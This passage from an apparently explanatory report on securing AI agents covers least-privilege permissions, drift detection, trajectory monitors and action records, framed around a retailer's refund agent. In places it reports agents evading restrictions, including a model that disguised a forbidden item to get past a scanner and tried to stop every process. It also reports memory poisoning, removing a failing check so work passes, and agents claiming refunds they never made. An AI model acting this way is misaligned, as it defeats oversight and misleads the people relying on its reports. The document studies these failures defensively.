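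MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope that the agent does not yet hold. The user can refuse, or allow it once, for the session or permanently. The agent gets a session token and never receives the real credentials, which MiniScope adds to a call only after checking it.

Zhu and colleagues built test requests around ten real applications and compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes. Commercial models chose the same minimal scopes as the solver in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and openly available models did so in 20 to 34 percent. With several applications, a request took 4.91 seconds without control, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail and Google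 Calendar connectors could change and delete items even though the interface only offered to read them.

These tests measured unnecessary access, delay and the number of prompts, but not how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope also does not guarantee protection against attacks that stay within a scope. If the retailer's agent has a scope for refunds, it can refund one order or eleven. Zhu and colleagues suggest limiting the arguments of tool calls as an extension, but they left it out because approving every detail could overwhelm users.

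The minimum depends on the measure used. Counting requests makes a scope with one destructive request smaller than a scope with four harmless ones, although Zhu and colleagues let developers choose another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they do not discuss whether the minimum is unique. Sometimes there may be no narrowest choice. For example, one tool might read every order of a single customer, and another the latest order of any customer. Neither permission contains the other, so the retailer has to decide which exposure is worse.

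### Narrowing at each step

The agent needs the refund tool only briefly during the complaint. A system can therefore show it only the tools that the next step requires, as AgenTRIM does. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) presents a more elaborate method, RACG.

RACG uses a description of what each tool requires and changes to work out which tools could move the task from its current state towards the goal. It then withholds any risky tool until the state contains evidence of authorization from a trusted source. In the lamp example, the agent would first see only the tool that reads the customer's history. The refund tool would appear after the order system confirmed the purchase, and a statement in the customer's message would not count as confirmation. Developers can adjust how heavily the method penalizes risk, so they can accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for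 more safety.

RACG needs no additional model training, but someone has to describe every tool accurately. If the description of the refund tool omits that the tool also emails the customer, RACG will show the tool at the wrong times.

Hiding a tool gives weaker protection than refusing individual calls. One of the defences that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent removed whole tools before the run. Agents completed fewer tasks with it than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because it could not allow a tool's harmless uses while blocking its harmful ones. A model may also call a tool it was never shown, so the gate still has to check the name and arguments of each call.

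*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that takes the opposite approach. It sets a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so instructions injected there cannot influence the ceiling. Other agents that help with the task can receive only part of that authority. The fixed ceiling makes the system less flexible if the task turns out to need something unexpected.

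### Which tool a model chooses

A task's policy may still allow several tools that could do the job. In the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 models six tools per scenario. All six could complete the task, but three granted unnecessary access. The narrower tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

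Models used a broader tool before trying all the narrower ones in anywhere from under 3 percent of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 64.9 percent (Qwen3-8B). Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a broader tool in 13 after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model to refuse harmful requests, which cut its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its unnecessary use of broader tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at this unnecessary use worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent with little loss on general tests. The retailer usually can't retrain a commercial model, so it would have to rely on instructions or labels.

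Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested tool labels and an instruction on eight models. The labels gave each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The instruction was to use the least access necessary and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before moving to a broader one. In this test, each narrower tool failed on its first call and worked on the second.

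| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
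| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The percentages show how often a model completed the task without any broader tool. Labels alone look more effective by the original benchmark's measure, cutting Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. But that measure stops counting once the model has tried every narrower tool, even though each would have worked on a second call. In most of the affected runs, the labels only delayed the use of a broader tool. They still had some real effect, because labels in the same format that gave response times didn't lower the rate for any of the eight models.

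Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broader tool, but it usually stopped after the three errors and reported the failure. The benchmark counts this as an incomplete task, though the retailer might prefer it to an agent that switches to a database administrator's tool to issue a refund. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, and labels made this more common.

This would happen less often with reliable tools than it did in the scenarios. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, the two smaller Qwen models used a broader tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 percent of scenarios. But Yang and colleagues had discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more access, so real choices may be harder. Labels and instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but removing the broader tool from the task's policy is more dependable.

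### Where a limit takes effect

A model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, so the instruction alone doesn't enforce a limit. When told to use the least access necessary, Qwen3.5-397B still used a broader tool than it needed in 53.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 77.2 percent without the instruction. The tool gateway, the credentials or the operating system can enforce a limit outside the model.

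A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks the name and arguments of each call, so it can allow a refund on order 4417 and refuse one on order 4418. It protects only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but then it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Building Progent into the runtime covers those too.

Many developers would have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) presents an audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. By default, all three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but they do not check whether each call is authorized with its actual arguments. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how product teams handle agents' risks, nine of the 35 developers had implemented access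 control.

**Credentials.** The service behind a tool can also enforce the limit by accepting only a narrow, short-lived credential. This works even if the agent gets around the gateway. Noyan points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons. But a credential can only be as narrow as the service allows. If a payment company offers only a general refund permission that isn't tied to an order number, the retailer still needs the gateway. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) adds that scoped tokens require software to manage them and can complicate work when they are too narrow.

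**The operating system.** Coding agents often have a tool that runs any command, and a single command might read one file, delete another and contact a website. A gateway would have to predict what the command will do, while a sandbox can block access to particular files or networks whatever the command is. But a sandbox can't distinguish one refund from another if both use the same connection to the payment service, so the retailer needs more than one of these layers.

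### Languages for writing policies

A company that already writes access rules for its applications can use the same languages for agents. Cedar, which Amazon developed, describes who may do what to which resource. A rule for the lamp would be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Order::"4417"
) when { context.amount <= 40 };
```

Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Amazon Verified Permissions, a cloud service, evaluates Cedar policies for applications. Open Policy Agent is a more general program that evaluates rules written in the Rego language against structured data. Many organizations use it through the Gatekeeper tool to check changes to Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of machines.

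Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages unsuited to the changing behaviour of agents, but the lamp rule shows that such a language can express a task's limit well enough. A process is still needed to create the rule when the complaint arrives and remove it afterwards. The runtime must also supply facts about earlier calls, such as how much this customer has already received, because the rule is checked against only the current request. Zhu and colleagues note that writing correct policies takes considerable expertise, and one mistaken condition can open a security gap or block legitimate work.

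### When a person has to decide

Some requests will fall outside any policy, and the usual fallback is to ask a person. For example, if a complaint involves two orders delivered in the same damaged box, the gate could hold the second refund until a member of staff approves it.

People who receive many such requests may stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so showing that users were careless would require knowing how often they approved harmful ones. If the retailer's agent asked for approval in 600 cases a month, ten of them harmful, and staff approved 93 percent regardless of content, about nine harmful actions would go through each month.

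The number of permission prompts depends on how the system groups decisions. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 percent of them, depending on the type of user. A simulated security-conscious user received about a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each type of request separately. Users who always grant permanent permission see even fewer, but their agent gradually regains the broad access that MiniScope was meant to prevent.

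A second model can make some of these decisions instead. In March 2026, Anthropic described such a system, called auto mode, for its coding agent Claude Code. An automatic approver doesn't get tired, but it can let harmful actions through and block harmless ones. Even a low rate of wrongful blocks adds up when almost every action is harmless. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful and the approver blocks 1 percent of the rest, it will block about 100 harmless actions. Attackers can also try to mislead the approver, as they can any model that reads their text.

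### Permitted steps that combine into harm

Narrow permissions do not prevent every harmful sequence. A customer with eleven past orders could file eleven complaints on different days. Each complaint would get its own policy, and each refund would be within the limit. Together, the refunds would return the whole year's spending, the same result the injected instruction was meant to achieve.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies enforcement at each tool call and limits on accumulated effects as the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The gaming company's outage was an accumulated effect.

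An agent can also leak information through a combination of permitted steps, such as reading a stranger's message, looking up private data and sending an email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes a limit that prevents an agent from having all three kinds of access in one session. Giving up a permission does not reset the limit, because what the agent has read stays in its context. The proposal is untested, and taken literally it would stop the retailer's agent from answering complaints, which requires all three. Letting the agent email only the address on the customer's account is a workable compromise, because it can then reveal a customer's data only to that customer.

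Several agents can produce such a combination even if each has narrow permissions. For example, one might read purchase histories and pass a summary to another that posts to a public page. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a pre-deployment analysis of how permissions spread across a company's agents might combine. The analysis can show which combinations need an approval step or a redesign, but it uses only the permissions granted to the agents and does not monitor what they do.

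The retailer can have its gate keep a running total of refunds and require approval once a customer has received two refunds or 120 dollars in a month. A third refund to the customer with eleven complaints would then need approval, but the rule would not catch fifty accounts that each make one false claim. A daily refund limit for the whole shop would catch them, but it would also stop legitimate refunds on the day of a product recall.

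## Detecting behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a lasting departure from an agent's baseline, the record of what it did before, or from the job it was given. An agent can drift without exceeding its limits. For example, a retailer might limit refunds per complaint and per day, but its agent might still start refunding customers who only asked where their parcel was, never giving any of them more than the price of one order. To notice this, the retailer has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its baseline or its assigned job.

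People use "drift" for four changes. The provider may alter the model or its instructions, the agent may lose sight of its goal during a long run, its inputs or tools may change, or its permissions may grow.

### Changes made by the provider

The retailer rents its model, so the agent's behaviour can change overnight even if the retailer changes nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic first reduced the model's default amount of reasoning because some users faced long waits. Later it tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter answers,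 which made the agent's code worse.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual ones. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems, and finding the cause of the bug took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and one test showed a 3 percent drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set during the investigation. Customers had noticed the problems sooner, and Fortune (2026) reports that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

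InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found. The retailer could count something similar, such as how often its agent reads a customer's history before issuing a refund.

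Averages can hide this kind of change. The longest-running fault in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) began on August 5, 2025, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31, and Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Users who had reached a wrong server once were likely to reach it again, so some had far worse results than the average suggested. For most of August, a detector would have had more evidence of the fault if it compared individual users than if it watched all requests together.

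### Losing the goal during a long run

An agent can also drift while its model and instructions stay the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, they used news articles and emails to press it towards the opposite aim, without ever ordering it to change.

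The researchers first ran the agent without this pressure and measured the share of its budget that it invested according to its goal. They then measured the same share under pressure and subtracted it from the first to get a drift score. If the agent invested 80 percent according to its goal without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, the score was 0.2. Each result was an average over 20 pairs of runs.

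Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they simply stated the emissions goal. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, reduced drift for every model. With these instructions, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

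Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit experiment with the stricter instructions and 10 runs per model. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 steps.

Neither experiment measured how long an operator would take to notice drift. The researchers had sorted every stock into one of two groups, so they could see a wrong purchase as soon as it happened, whereas the retailer has no list of correct refunds.

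### Changed inputs and tools

Menon and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the earlier messages, while keeping the instructions and pressure the same. They gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, then let them manage the fund for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the weaker agent's drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

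In a longer version, the fund had temporarily pursued low emissions, and the agent was then due to return to pursuing profit. Most models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old environmental ones. A detector that examines only tool calls would miss this, because a sale that never happens produces no call. The detector would also have to examine the portfolio. At the retailer, the equivalent would be complaints that the agent leaves open.

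The effect depends on the setting. When agents had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered from the weaker agent's mistakes. The retailer should still be careful about letting one agent take over a complaint that another has partly handled.

Tools and stored memories are inputs too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and covers tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. It also cites an attack that planted text in an agent's memory in 98.2 percent of attempts. Such text can affect an unrelated session weeks later. A harmless update can also change behaviour. If the order system starts marking parcels as delivered when they reach a depot, the agent will refuse refunds it used to grant.

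### Growing permissions

An agent's access can expand while its behaviour stays the same. Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope calls this authority drift. It can happen when an agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, or someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up. Each addition may look reasonable, but nobody reviews the agent's total access.

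Kovalsky's example is Drift, a sales chat agent made by Salesloft whose name is unrelated to behavioural drift. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts and took data from more than 700 organizations. The case shows the harm broad access can do, but it is weaker evidence of permissions growing over time, because Kovalsky doesn't report which permissions the agent had at the start or later. He also doesn't say how long detection took, only that the FBI and CISA issued an advisory in September.

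Growth in permissions is the easiest of the four changes to detect. The retailer can compare this week's list of permissions with the list it approved and see any additions directly, without statistics. Removing unused permissions is a separate task, covered earlier.

### From features to a baseline

For the other three changes, the retailer first chooses features, the measurable aspects of behaviour it will compare.

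| Feature | What the retailer could measure |
|---|---|
| Tool mix | Shares of reads, emails and refunds among all calls |
| Resources touched | Customers and orders opened for each complaint |
| Argument patterns | Refund amounts, and email addresses not on the account |
| Refusals | Requests the agent declines, and calls the policy gate blocks |
| Outcomes | Complaints reopened, and refunds that staff later reverse |

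It should also count total calls. The gaming company's agent overloaded the monitoring system with the same kind of query it had always made, so the mix of tools it used might hardly have changed.

The retailer then collects a baseline from the action logs. A guide by specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that the guide puts the highest-risk agents first, but notes the drawback that these agents are already running while the data is collected. Simulation traces could serve as a rough substitute during that month, though they may differ from real work.

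A thirty-day baseline will not include Christmas or the January returns. The retailer can add seasonal data later, but it should not let the baseline update automatically. If each month became the baseline for the next, the agent's behaviour could change a lot in small steps without looking unusual. After a deliberate change, such as a new model, the retailer needs a new baseline and should keep the old one to compare the agent's behaviour before and after.

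### Comparing the tool mix

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of shares has moved from its baseline. Let *e* be the expected share of a category, taken from the baseline, and *a* the actual share now. Then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*),

where the sum covers all categories. Every term is zero or positive, so a fall in one category cannot cancel a rise in another. Suppose the agent's calls used to be 70 percent reads, 25 percent emails and 5 percent refunds, and are now 60, 25 and 15 percent.

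| Tool | *e* | *a* | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Emails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refunds | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| Total | | | 0.125 |

The shares of reads and refunds both changed by ten percentage points, but refunds contribute seven times as much to the population stability index (PSI) because their share tripled. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a small change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate one, and anything higher a large one.

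The rule of thumb does not account for the number of calls. If nothing had changed and the calls were independent, a sample of 1,000 calls would exceed a PSI of about 0.006 only one time in 20. For 100 calls, that threshold is about 0.06. The shift in the example is therefore well beyond chance at either sample size, although calls from the same complaint are related, so chance variation is larger than these figures suggest.

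The index would be the same if the retailer had recalled a lamp and the agent was correctly refunding everyone who had bought it. PSI measures how much the mix changed, and someone still has to find out why. It also stays at zero if refunds remain 5 percent of calls while the average refund rises from 40 dollars to 90, unless the retailer sorts refunds into price bands and treats each band as a category. If the agent uses a tool that is absent from the baseline, *e* is zero and the formula is undefined, so the first use of a new tool should raise an alarm by itself.

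### Adding up small changes

Daily comparisons can miss a slow rise because each day looks much like the one before. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over many days. Let *x*ₜ be the refund share on day *t*, *m* its baseline average and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*),

and the detector raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*.

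Suppose the refund share starts at 5 percent and rises by 0.2 percentage points a day. The retailer sets *k* to 0.5 points and *h* to 4. Without random variation, the total stays at zero for two days, then climbs through 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.6. It passes 4 on the ninth day, when the share is 6.8 percent. An alarm that triggers when a single day's share exceeds 8 percent would not go off until the sixteenth day.

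A lower alarm threshold *h* gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. A patient attacker could exploit the allowance, because a refund share held just below 5.5 percent of calls never adds to the total. At 10,000 calls a month, this allows up to 50 extra refunds a month.

### Testing the model directly

When the tool mix shifts, the provider may have changed the model, or customers may be complaining about different things. To tell which, the retailer can send the model the same prompts as before and use a two-sample test to estimate whether the old and new answers could have come from the same model.

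*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from both. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the sum of the average similarities within each set of answers, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. It is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. The tester can estimate how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the source labels many times and recalculating the statistic.

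With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations included compressing the model to save money. The researchers then tested, for less than a dollar each, 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. A customer without a trusted copy of the model can detect drift by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

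*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually no more often than its false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, which could lead a tester to accuse an honest provider.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, test which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and vary their order so that position does not matter. They record 50 choices in each of 20 such situations, then compare how often the model chose each tool with how often the reference model did. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never reported a difference between two samples from the same model. When the researchers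 added extra instructions to five unchanged models, it wrongly reported a different model 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the test by Gao and colleagues. A newer text-based method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), was wrong 53 percent of the time.

A test that tolerates extra instructions is useful for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it can miss changes to the instructions, which the retailer would also want to know about. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of a model's text and can also detect some injected instructions.

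Cost matters if the retailer wants to test often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses short prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing. Once a tester has found five such prompts, each check needs only three answers to each. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 2.20 dollars a year. At that cost, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, while the best earlier method that also used only the model's answers scored 0.61. An older method by some of the same researchers, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), can detect a single step of further training, but it needs the model's numerical probabilities, which many services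 do not reveal.

The researchers monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public notes directly confirmed one of them, saying that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The researchers counted a change only after it had lasted four days, so an operator using the same rule would wait at least that long for an alarm.

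None of these tests would have caught the 2026 problems with Claude Code if a customer had run them on the model alone. Anthropic changed the coding product around the model, and customers who called the model directly were unaffected. The retailer should therefore send its test complaints through the whole agent, including its instructions and tools. It should also expect false alarms, because a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run every night, will report a change about 18 times a year even if nothing has changed.

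### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector that examines individual runs has a harder problem, because bad runs are rare. Let *b* be the share of runs that are bad, *c* the share of bad runs the detector catches and *f* the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are right is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly runs are bad, and the detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 100 false ones each month, so about 9 percent of its alarms will be true.

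| Bad runs in 10,000 | Caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The last row uses the error rates from the small trial of AgentGuardian. At those rates, the retailer's staff would look at more than a hundred alarms for each real problem.

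Alarms can be good enough to use even if only 9 percent of them are right. If a person needs ten minutes per alarm, checking all 109 takes about 18 hours a month and finds nine or ten bad runs. But a company with a thousand times as many runs would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers. It could instead run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged runs. If that check kept 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, about 63 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar language models.

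### Monitors that read the whole run

In some bad runs, every action looks acceptable by itself. A trajectory monitor, usually a second language model, therefore reads the sequence of actions and judges where it is heading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains why the company built one. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one case, it split up and disguised a forbidden item, so a scanner that checked for the complete item did not detect it.

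OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The company gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate, so the result cannot be used in the calculation above. Some of the improvement could be luck, because the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The severity rating also deserves some caution, since one of the missed actions was a command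 to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy. An article by AiNews describes another OpenAI system, in which GPT-5.4 reads the complete record of each session run by the company's internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and assigns it a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. That is fast enough to correct a line of code before release, but the retailer's refund would already have gone out. The retailer would need a monitor that checks the agent during the run, at least before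 calls that move money.

### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to slow the agent down, which Oso's private beta could do. Stronger responses include removing a permission, revoking the agent's credentials and suspending the agent.

Orchid Security, which sells software for managing accounts and access, announced a product that offers most of these. According to Help Net Security's *Orchid Security targets AI agent risk with drift detection and kill switches*, the product compares an agent's behaviour with its intended purpose and approved access. If the behaviour doesn't match, the product can reduce permissions, revoke credentials, disconnect tools, suspend the work or activate a kill switch. These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement includes no error rates.

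The AWS and SANS guide recommends that the operator take several measures at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions, block outgoing connections, disable tools while preserving the agent's state, and restrict data access while increasing logging. It also recommends circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold.

In the main example, there are about 10.5 false alarms for every true one, so automatically suspending the agent on each alarm is worthwhile only if stopping it on a true alarm prevents at least about 10.5 times as much harm as a wrongful stop causes. That is plausible for an agent that can delete a database, but not for one that answers questions about opening hours. The retailer could hold refunds for human review after a single alarm, and suspend the whole agent only if several features change together. Automatic suspension could also let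 an attacker shut down the shop's customer service by setting off alarms on purpose.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. AISI took about three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions, but only about an hour to stop the runs.

### Detection or permissions

Some security specialists doubt that this effort is worthwhile. *Agent firewalls are the wrong abstraction*, as summarised by the link site Backlist, argues that permissions and sandboxes constrain dangerous actions better than an AI layer that infers them afterwards. A permission does not need a month of data, produces the same result every time, and takes effect before the harm occurs.

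The AWS and SANS guide recommends baselines but partly agrees with this view. It says the most critical pattern for securing agents is to refuse every tool call that no rule permits. Help Net Security adds that this protection works even while the baseline is incomplete. Although Orchid sells drift detection, it also traces the problem to excess access that agents inherit.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the case for permissions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the OpenAI agent never abandoned its objective. It was told to find and exploit weaknesses, and it kept doing so after the barrier around the exercise had failed. A detector that compared its behaviour with its goal would have found no drift, but a working block on outside connections would have stopped the agent. A detector that monitored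 which machines the agent contacted might also have caught the attack, so the case is stronger evidence against comparing behaviour with goals than against drift detection in general.

DeBardeleben describes an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent can get the program to finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the check that revealed the error. Permissions can't prevent this without also blocking legitimate repairs, which require changing the same settings. He proposes independent monitoring in addition to limits on authority, because the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

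| Failure | Behavioural detection | Permissions and sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction to refund a year of orders | May notice after several refunds | Refuse all but the order in the complaint |
| The gaming company's overload | Notices if it counts queries | Allow it unless a rule limits the rate |
| Worse decisions after a model update | Notices if it measures outcomes | Allow them |
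| New access that the agent has not used | Misses it, because behaviour is unchanged | Prevent it only if someone reviews new grants |
| An attack spread thinly over many weeks | May miss it | Allow it if every step is within the limits |

Chu gives an example of an attack spread thinly over time, in which a document alters an agent's memory and influences a different session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that span sessions, so nobody can say how often detectors catch them. Only one researcher classified the papers, but the finding that no benchmark tests these attacks depends less on fine judgements than the survey's exact counts do.

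Rules and drift detection overlap less than the dispute suggests. If the retailer can describe a harmful action in advance, such as emailing a purchase history to an unknown address, a rule will stop it more reliably and more cheaply than a detector. Detection is more useful when each action is legitimate and the harm comes from the number, pattern or quality of the decisions.

### Behaviour that was wrong from the first day

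Both approaches can miss an agent that has always behaved badly. Suppose that since its launch, the retailer's agent has refunded anyone who asked without checking whether the order arrived. The policy allows a refund for each complaint. The baseline contains thousands of these mistakes, so the PSI is zero and CUSUM never rises.

Such a baseline can even make an improvement look like a fault. A company that started using Claude Code in mid-March 2026 would have collected its first weeks of data while the model was reasoning less than before. When Anthropic restored the earlier setting on April 7, a detector might have flagged the better behaviour as drift.

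The retailer needs a standard that does not come from the agent's own past. Orchid's comparison with an intended purpose is meant to provide one, but someone has to state that purpose precisely. "Handle complaints fairly" is too vague to help a detector determine whether a particular refund was correct.

Before launch, the retailer can ask experienced staff to decide 200 past complaints, then compare the agent's decisions with theirs. After launch, the staff can check a random sample of runs every month, including runs that raised no alarm. If the agent wrongly refunds 5 percent of complaints, a sample of 60 will include at least one such refund about 95 percent of the time. Finding rarer mistakes takes far larger samples, as it does in simulation, so this method is useful for common errors, and rare ones need targeted tests.

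## Recording an agent's actions

Staff who check a sample of the retailer's runs need to know what the agent did in each one. The agent's closing message is the quickest source to check but the least reliable. Suppose the agent tells a customer that it has refunded 40 dollars for a broken lamp. That message could be false because the agent never called the refund tool, the policy gate refused the call, or the payment service accepted the request but failed to pay. A recorded tool call would show that the agent asked for a refund, and the payment service's records would show whether any money moved.

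### Work that agents claim but have not done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. Code could check the database behind each run to see whether the agent had made the right changes. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that is not in the database. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. In the retail tasks, 47 percent of failed runs ended this way, or about one in ten of all retail runs.

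In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state independently, the share was only 3 percent. This suggests that a second source of information discourages false claims, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the final message, and people agreed with the sorting in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

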